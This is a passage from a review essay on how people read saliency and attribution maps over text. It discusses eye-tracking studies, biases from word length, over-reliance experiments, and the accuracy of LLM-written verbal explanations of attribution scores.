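
Apart from colour itself, only word length had an effect in all five experiments, which covered two languages, two tasks, and both random scores and two real attribution methods. Display order had an effect in four.

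Grammatical role mattered in all three experiments in which the model supposedly checked facts but in neither of the two about reviews, a pattern that neither paper points out. Schuff and colleagues had suggested after the German study that time expressions, numbers and subordinate clauses matter more for judging facts than for judging sentiment. The Wikipedia results fit that idea and strengthen the case that readers' own view of the task influences their ratings. But the fact-checking sentences also came from different sources than the reviews, so the task may not be the only reason.

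The remaining effects are less dependable. Sentence length had an effect in the first two experiments but in none of the later three. Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capitalization with both kinds of score, but their detailed results for SHAP give it a p-value of 0.71, which is far from significant.

One team ran all five experiments, using the same question, rating scale and method of analysis. No independent replication seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026.

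### Where readers look

When people rate a word that has been pointed out to them, the rating doesn't show whether they would have looked at it on their own. Eye trackers can record where people look by measuring fixations, the short pauses in which the eye takes in a word. There seems to be no published eye-tracking study of attribution maps over running text, but several studies have examined other kinds of marked text.

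The closest study is *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024). It tests a technique that prints the less essential parts of a sentence in paler letters, using five shades. 24 students read passages from a graduate admissions test, some with this shading and some in plain print. They looked at the darkest words for over 100 milliseconds longer than the palest, and skipped pale words more often. There were no such differences for the same words in plain print, so the shading must have caused them.

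The students often looked at words such as "however" and "therefore" even when these were pale, and at the beginnings and ends of paragraphs. When a long stretch was pale, they tended to look at some of it, perhaps because they were uneasy about skipping so much.

These shades showed which words a sentence can do without, not which words influenced a model, and the experimenters had explained this to the students. The shades were also applied to the letters themselves. When the background is coloured instead, words without a tint are still solid black and easy to read. But if background colours guide the eye at all in this way, readers will spend less time on pale words and find it harder to notice when an uncoloured word should have been coloured.

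The same study suggests that reading habits could also explain the effect of word length, since people who skim skip words mainly because they are short. In the rating experiments, however, the question named the word, so participants had to find it even if it was short. The result with bars also suggests that the effect comes from coloured area rather than reading habits.

*Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) studied yes-or-no highlighting. Twelve people read short texts about animals and then answered a question from memory. The texts were plain, had about half of their facts highlighted, or had small icons next to those facts. Participants spent a larger share of their reading time looking at highlights than at icons. Reading times and the number of correct answers did not differ significantly between versions, though participants felt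 more rushed with highlights than with the other two. With twelve participants, the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.

Huth and colleagues also describe two earlier eye-tracking studies. In one, by Chi and colleagues, about half of all fixations fell on highlighted areas. In the other, by Yeari and colleagues, readers looked at highlighted passages but also at important passages that were not highlighted, and the highlighting did not affect how much they remembered. Both highlighting and the reader's sense of what is important affect where people look, and both also seem to influence the ratings of coloured words.

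Two other studies combine explanations with eye tracking for different purposes. In *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, Wu, Bolliger and colleagues compared a model's gradient scores with how long people fixated on each word, to see whether the words important to the model were also important to readers. *Does this explanation help?* used eye tracking and interviews to test displays for four explanation methods, and found that users don't necessarily prefer simple explanations.

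### How much the distortions matter

Jacovi and colleagues call their study only a "proof of existence" for one plausible and common setting. It shows that such influences can occur, but not how strong they are for other readers, languages and displays. The same is true of the three earlier experiments.

Nearly all the participants were crowdworkers who had no stake in the answers. A developer who examines a map of her own model knows its output and the attribution method, and can test a suspicion by changing the text. She is probably less likely to dismiss a red full stop, because she has seen models rely on punctuation. There is less reason to expect expertise to protect her from the effect of coloured area, but no experiment has tested this.

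Asking about one word at a time also differs from ordinary use, where readers scan a whole map for whatever stands out. It draws their attention to words they would otherwise have passed over, so the ratings may understate how often people ignore short or pale words. Ratings are also self-reports, so two people who understand a map in the same way can choose different numbers, and one person's ratings can drift upwards over 150 sentences without any change in how they read the colours. This objection applies more to the effects of order and rank than to the effect of word length, since it is hard to see why people's use of the scale would depend on the number of letters.

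The experiments by Schuff and colleagues used a single colour scale, from white to red, and did not test maps with one colour for positive scores and another for negative scores.

In all these studies, the distortions are small compared with the effect of colour, so a dark short word still looks more important than a pale long one. But when two shades are close, as with "overlong" at 1.00 and "Not" at 0.83, a modest bias can decide which word seems more important. Small biases also matter more when someone combines impressions from many maps, for example to learn which kinds of word a model relies on. If long words always seem slightly more important than they are, reading more maps won't correct the error.

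Tenney and colleagues judged the bias towards long segments to be minor in their own case studies with Sequence Salience. The random-score experiments are better evidence on whether the bias exists, because word length still shifted the ratings even though the scores were unrelated to it.

It is plausible that misreading the colours matters little when someone is looking for a suspicious passage in a prompt, but much less plausible when they are comparing two passages of similar shade. Sequence Salience also colours whole sentences and paragraphs, which can differ in area by a factor of ten or more, while the experiments tested only single words. Readers may well discount the size of a paragraph, just as the effect of word length levelled off or reversed for very long words, but nobody has yet repeated the rating experiment with sentences or paragraphs.

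## Experiments on tasks, and comparisons with other presentations

A reader can judge every shade in a saliency map correctly and still not be helped by it. To test whether coloured words help, researchers give people a task, such as spotting fake reviews or predicting a model's output, and compare how well they do with different displays.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the other half. The model, a linear classifier with one fixed weight per word, correctly labelled 87 per cent of the 320 reviews set aside for testing. Each worker saw one type of display, studied three examples and judged 20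 reviews. Each display had 80 workers, so every test review received five judgements under each display.

The saliency map coloured the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue. Lai and Tan left out the signs of the weights because they would have revealed the model's answer, so workers could see that a word mattered but not whether it counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive".

| Shown with the review | Correct answers |
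|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The model's answer and the map | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and a statement that it is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, workers did no better than chance. Seeing the map without the model's answer improved their accuracy slightly but significantly, and shades were not significantly better than marking the same ten words in one colour. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain depended on the three examples. One was a deceptive review with many highlighted uses of "my", and a worker reported looking for the same pattern in the other reviews.

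Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and adding the map raised it by another 10.6. That looks like a success for the map. But the model was right far more often than the workers, so they could gain those points simply by following it more often. With the map, they followed 78.7 per cent of its answers. Someone who followed that share at random would be right this often:

$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 = 0.71$$

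The workers reached 72.5 per cent, and only about one point of that could come from skill in telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. With the real map, workers also did not follow the model's right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones.

Lai and Tan also tested a map of randomly chosen words. Although this map contained no information about the model, workers who saw it followed the model's answer 73.4 per cent of the time, significantly more often than with no map. By the same calculation, this should have raised their accuracy to about 67 per cent, a gain roughly half that of the real map. Workers followed the model more often with the real map than with the random one, so they must have taken something from the words themselves. But merely adding detail also made the model more convincing, as did a statement that the model was right only 50 per cent of the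 time.

### When people are as accurate as the model

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best human-AI team. Lai and Tan's task fits that description. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

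The two results are compatible, because following a model more often only helps if the model is usually right when it and the person disagree. On a yes-or-no question, a person and a model with the same accuracy are each right in half of their disagreements, so switching to the model's answer at random doesn't change the person's accuracy on average. In the hotel task, the model would be right in about 86 per cent of disagreements, assuming that its errors and the workers' were unrelated. Any display that makes people defer to the model will therefore look helpful in that task, even if people learn nothing from the display.

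### Predicting and changing a model's output

In a simulation test, researchers check whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its answers rather than the right ones. But people can do well without understanding the model. If it is usually right, they can predict its answers just by reading the text, and an explanation can also give the answer away.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their simulation tests to avoid both problems. They chose test cases so that knowing the true label would not help, and in one of the tests people studied explanations beforehand but saw none for the cases they had to predict. Of the five kinds of explanation they compared, LIME clearly helped with tabular data but not with text. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped. The tests did not compare different ways of drawing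 the same scores.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, again used hotel reviews. Crowdworkers tried to predict a model's answers and to edit reviews so that the model became less confident in its original answer. Those who were shown highlighted words saw them only during their training, so they had to remember what they had learned for the test. For a linear model, people who had seen its word weights lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanations. For BERT, highlights from a linear model that imitated it also gave people this advantage, but highlights from common attribution methods did not.

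A likely reason is that someone who has seen a linear model's weight for "my" can use it in any other review, whereas a word's effect on BERT often changes with the surrounding words. Highlights can therefore teach people about a model if they show a recurring pattern. However, the imitation only approximates BERT, so the highlights that worked best for editing may not have been the most faithful.

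### Heat maps against verbal descriptions

A computer program can also describe attribution scores in sentences. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of generated description against a heat map and an extractive rationale, which marks words without varying the shade. The heat maps and both kinds of description were based on integrated gradients for BERT's classifications of film reviews and news articles.

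For the first kind of description, a program searches the scores for influential words and short spans and inserts them into ready-made sentences. These sentences can therefore only name words that the search selected. One search moves a window along the text and averages the scores of the words inside. If the average exceeds a threshold based on the text's highest scores, the span becomes a candidate. The program then joins neighbouring candidates and keeps those that account for most of the total score.

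For the second kind, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score in brackets after each word and wrote a free description. Ten people with degrees in computational linguistics or related training then guessed BERT's answer from the text and one of the displays. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how easy each display was to understand.

| Display | Film reviews: correct guesses | News: correct guesses | Film reviews: ease | News: ease |
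|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 91% | 80% | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Extractive rationale | 86% | not tested | 4.00 | not tested |
| Ready-made sentences | 88% | 80% | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5's description | 94% | 78% | 5.88 | 5.77 |

GPT-3.5's descriptions received the best ratings for ease on both tasks and also for helpfulness. They led to the most correct guesses for film reviews but the fewest for news. The two-point difference for news is too small to count against them, but the higher ratings clearly did not go with better guesses. The ready-made sentences were rated easier than the heat map for film reviews and slightly harder for news, so the evidence that they are easier to understand is mixed.

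Nobody in the experiment guessed BERT's answers from the text alone, so it is impossible to tell how much any of the displays helped. A person who reads a film review can often guess how a good classifier will label it. The cases where BERT was wrong are more informative, because a sensible reading of the text suggests the wrong guess. In these cases, people guessed BERT's answer for film reviews correctly 74 per cent of the time with heat maps and 85 per cent with GPT-3.5's descriptions. For news, the figures were 70 per cent with heat maps and 65 per cent with descriptions.

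The advantage for film reviews may arise because the descriptions hinted at BERT's answer. GPT-3.5 often stated the answer in its descriptions, and Feldhus and colleagues deleted the label and close synonyms before showing the descriptions to anyone. But one description also includes the statement that the important words "are associated with positive emotions", which practically gives the answer away. A reader can guess the label from such a sentence without learning which words produced it.

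GPT-3.5 also misreported the scores. When describing one news article, it listed "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. When describing a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in all its descriptions of news articles, but in only 72.5 per cent of those of film reviews. The label "negative sentiment" often caused the confusion there, because a negative score means only that a word counted against the predicted class. These results are for a model from March 2023, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes of this kind.

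A less obvious fault was that GPT-3.5 tended to leave out important words that would seem odd to a reader, such as function words. Participants in Schuff and colleagues' rating experiments similarly discounted a red full stop. A heat map at least shows the full stop in red, but if a description omits it, readers are unlikely to notice that the model relied on punctuation.

In a questionnaire afterwards, eight of the participants rated associations and summaries as the most useful parts of GPT-3.5's descriptions, and did not find numerical scores useful. So they mostly liked what GPT-3.5 had added to the scores. The ready-made sentences add nothing to the scores, and Feldhus and colleagues found them too repetitive to satisfy lay readers on their own.

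### Following the AI when it is wrong

Sentences may also persuade people more strongly than colours do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, separately measured over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it is right).

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with 95 participants, 47 of them trained tutors and 48 recruited online. Participants read tutors' responses to students and decided whether each was effective praise, meaning praise that acknowledges the student's effort instead of just "good job". Each person judged 20 responses without AI, 20 with GPT-4's verdict alone, and 60 with the verdict plus a written explanation, highlights or both. The researchers selected the responses so that GPT-4 judged 16 of every 20 correctly.

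The table combines the published figures for the two groups. In the row without AI, the first two columns give the error rates on the responses that GPT-4 got wrong and those it got right.

| Display | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict and written explanation | 77% | 14% | 74% |
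| Verdict, highlights and written explanation | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written explanations significantly raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance. Highlights had no significant effect on either. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and people remained less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

The first row shows that over-reliance includes many mistakes people would have made without deferring to GPT-4, since they were wrong about 53 per cent of these responses even without AI. The verdict raised that figure by 18 points, and written explanations raised it by about 6 more.

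The two effects of written explanations partly cancel out. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and $o$ and $u$ are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

Written explanations raised $o$ by about 6 points and lowered $u$ by about 3. In every 20 responses, they added about a quarter of a mistake on the four where GPT-4 was wrong and removed about half a mistake on the other 16, a net reduction of about a quarter of a mistake. If both effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, explanations would add mistakes overall once the AI was right in fewer than about two thirds of cases.

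The lack of an effect from highlights is weak evidence that highlighting is harmless. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per display, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The highlights also came from GPT-4 rather than an attribution method, and GPT-4 marked the passages that met the standard for effective praise. It presumably had little to mark in a response it rejected, whereas it could give reasons for the rejection in a written explanation.

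The tutors followed GPT-4's wrong verdicts less often than the other participants (66 against 74 per cent, averaged over all five conditions), but they made more mistakes when GPT-4 was right (20 against 13 per cent). Since GPT-4 was right most of the time, the tutors were less accurate overall. Without AI, the two groups did equally well, so the tutors may have trusted their own judgement more than their results justified.

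People also took longer to respond when they saw an explanation. They took 10 to 13 seconds per response with any kind of explanation, compared with 6 to 7 seconds with the verdict alone. Highlights took about as long as written explanations, even though they added no text.

### Similar information as highlights, bars and text

The highlights and written explanations in the tutoring study contained different information, so their form may not be the only reason for the difference. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, tried to vary only the form. Participants predicted whether a university student would drop out, using a table of grades, debts and other facts. The AI's explanation gave an importance score for each fact, shown as red and green highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as text. The highlights therefore coloured table cells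 rather than words in a sentence.

People first gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each. When the AI's suggestion differed from their first answer, they switched to it 43 per cent of the time. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, bar charts by 4.9 and highlights by 1.5, though the effect of highlights was not statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise, and the true factor for text could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 22.

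Text was especially persuasive for people without experience of AI. They switched to the AI's answer in 77 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 73 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. The text made them trust the AI more without helping them recognize its mistakes.

Spillner and colleagues tested highlights in a first round, for which they fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and then worked out scores to match. They tested bar charts and texts in a second round, with a real model and SHAP scores. The scores were of the same kind in both rounds, but the difference in persuasiveness between the forms could partly be due to the change of system.

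People also spent 1.9 times as long on their final answer with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text. Much of the extra time is reading time. But in the second round, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of those who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. In that case the AI's suggestion had agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across all displays, people took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

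An explanation can therefore prevent a shared mistake only if people read it even when they see no need to. Highlights might have an advantage here because people see them while looking at the data. In this study, though, the highlights appeared only after the first answer, and nobody tested whether they helped people notice more.

### Written reasons against coloured words

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, the 2026 study of fake reviews, found that users strongly preferred written explanations to highlighted words. 166 online shoppers saw six product reviews, each with a written explanation of why it was real or fake and a version of the review with words highlighted in red and green. They then compared the two on 13 statements, using a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The researchers grouped the statements into six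 measures.

| Measure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +1.33 |
| Understandability | +1.31 |
| Trust | +1.22 |
| Support for a decision | +1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | +1.04 |
| Low mental effort | +0.83 |

Written explanations did clearly better on all six measures, but the six results are not independent. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99, and trust with support for a decision at 0.96. People apparently based most of their answers on one general opinion. Only mental effort was fairly distinct from the other measures.

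In the comments, one participant wrote of the highlights, "I cannot understand what it means", and saw no reason behind the selection of words. Another asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. Others wanted fewer highlights. The few who saw an advantage in highlighting mentioned speed, and some found the written explanations too long or repetitive.

These are fair complaints about highlights as an explanation for shoppers. Marking "recommend" in red shows that the word mattered to a classifier, but not why it makes a review look fake. Genuine and fake reviews also use much the same vocabulary, so single words are weak evidence in this task, as the researchers point out. Highlights might have done better in sentiment analysis, where it is largely obvious why a word like "dreadful" matters.

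The comparison is uneven, however, partly because people were comparing explanations of two different systems. The highlights came from applying layer-wise relevance propagation to a classifier trained to detect fake reviews. The written explanations came from ChatGPT 5.0, which classified the reviews itself and explained its own decisions.

The researchers also designed the written reasons to follow how users think. In interviews, ten people had described how they recognize fake reviews, for example by contradictions, excessive praise or a lack of drawbacks. The researchers put these clues into ChatGPT's instructions and told it to explain how each would strike a human reader. They state that they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. A second set of instructions asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language", and persuasiveness and trust were among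 the measures on which ChatGPT's explanations won.

The highlighted versions had flaws that better design could fix. They printed the reviews in lower case, without full stops or commas, and broke lines in the middle of words. One written explanation gave awkward punctuation as a sign of a fake, but the highlighted text had hardly any punctuation left to colour. The highlighted copy was also much harder to read than the original review, though people could still consult the original.

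In one case the written reasons were wrong about the product. The scenario asked people to imagine choosing an e-book, and the review was a garbled story about a camping trip. ChatGPT correctly called it fake, partly because the story contradicted and repeated itself. But it also gave as a reason that the reviewer never mentioned the Kindle's screen or battery life, apparently taking the review to be about an e-reader rather than an e-book. The published results combine all six reviews, so they don't show whether this mistake made anyone think less of the explanation.

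The researchers concede that they did not test whether the explanations matched what either system had computed, and that they measured only opinions. They warn that explanations of this kind can persuade and mislead. They also say that their comparison applies only to fake reviews, not to highlighting in general. All six of ChatGPT's classifications were correct, so the experiment could not show whether people would have noticed a wrong classification if its explanation was convincing.

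### Colours with checked text

Several participants in the fake-review study asked for short explanations combined with selected highlights. In the tutoring study, that combination had the highest accuracy, at 75 per cent, though its lead was not statistically significant. It also had the highest over-reliance.

Checking the text against the scores can make such a combination safer. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application that does this. A user enters a prompt, and the language model OLMo-2 continues it. ELIA computes attribution scores and draws them as a coloured grid of input and output tokens, like Inseq's. A second model, which can process both images and text, then writes an explanation from a picture of the grid and a summary of the main scores.

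The second model next lists every claim in its own explanation that can be checked. A program compares claims about particular tokens with the scores. For a claim that a token is significant, for instance, the program checks whether the token's score is above a fixed threshold. The second model evaluates claims that can't be reduced to a number, following strict rules. The user sees which claims passed and which failed.

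With integrated gradients, 56 of 61 claims passed the check, compared with 59 of 68 for plain gradients and 66 of 75 for a method that hides parts of the input. Overall, about one claim in nine did not pass, even though the model was given both the picture and a summary of the scores. Without the check, readers would have had no sign of a problem with these claims.

But a check can pass when it covers only part of a claim. In a published example, OLMo-2 completes a sentence about the capital of France. According to the explanation, the token "of" had considerable influence and helped the model connect "capital" with "France" and produce "Paris". ELIA marks this whole claim as verified, but its only evidence is that the token's average score, 0.15, is above the threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that the token had influence, but not the account of how it worked, which readers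 are most likely to remember.

A stricter version could put the mark only on the part of the sentence that the program has checked. It could also list the highest-scoring tokens that the text doesn't mention, since checking claims can't detect omissions, such as the function words that GPT-3.5 left out.

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 undergraduates in computer science. The attribution grid received a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study, and some students found it confusing even with a written explanation beside it. On multiple-choice questions about the displays, students with little experience of language models scored 95 per cent and the most experienced scored 100 per cent. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that ELIA lowers the barrier for beginners, but scores were so high overall that there was little room for a larger one. No group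 used the grid without the written explanation, so the study can't show what the explanation added. The low rating for the grid also may not apply to coloured running text.

### Why the measures disagree

Accuracy on a task depends on the AI as much as on the display. In the invented example below, readers of display B reject right answers less often than readers of display A, but follow wrong ones more often:

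| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers reject a right answer | 15% | 10% |
| Readers follow a wrong answer | 70% | 90% |
| Correct overall if the AI is right 80% of the time | 74% | 74% |
| Correct overall if the AI is right 60% of the time | 63% | 58% |

With the better AI, average accuracy is the same for both displays, but readers of display B miss nine out of ten of the AI's mistakes, which matters a great deal if their job is to catch them. With the weaker AI, display A also gives higher accuracy. Studies should therefore report the two error rates alongside average accuracy, which applies only to an AI of similar quality.

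People's accuracy and their reliance on the model don't measure whether they understand it. Someone who follows every answer of an 87 per cent accurate model gets 87 per cent of the answers right without looking at the explanation, which is better than any group of workers did in Lai and Tan's experiment. People show understanding when they can predict that the model will go wrong, or know which word to change to alter its answer. Tests of this are rarer because they take longer and need carefully chosen texts.

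Preferences are a less direct measure of understanding, because people form them without knowing whether an explanation is true. They can judge whether it is clear, whether it fits what they already believe and whether it gives reasons they would accept from another person. Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such subjective measures failed to predict performance on decision tasks, in line with Hase and Bansal's finding. Preferences are still relevant evidence for a shopper who wants a usable reason, but they can mislead a developer who wants to know what the model did. If a sentiment model relies on full stops, a faithful map will colour them, and readers will probably find it confusing and give a better rating to a paragraph about the reviewer's tone, which hides the fault.
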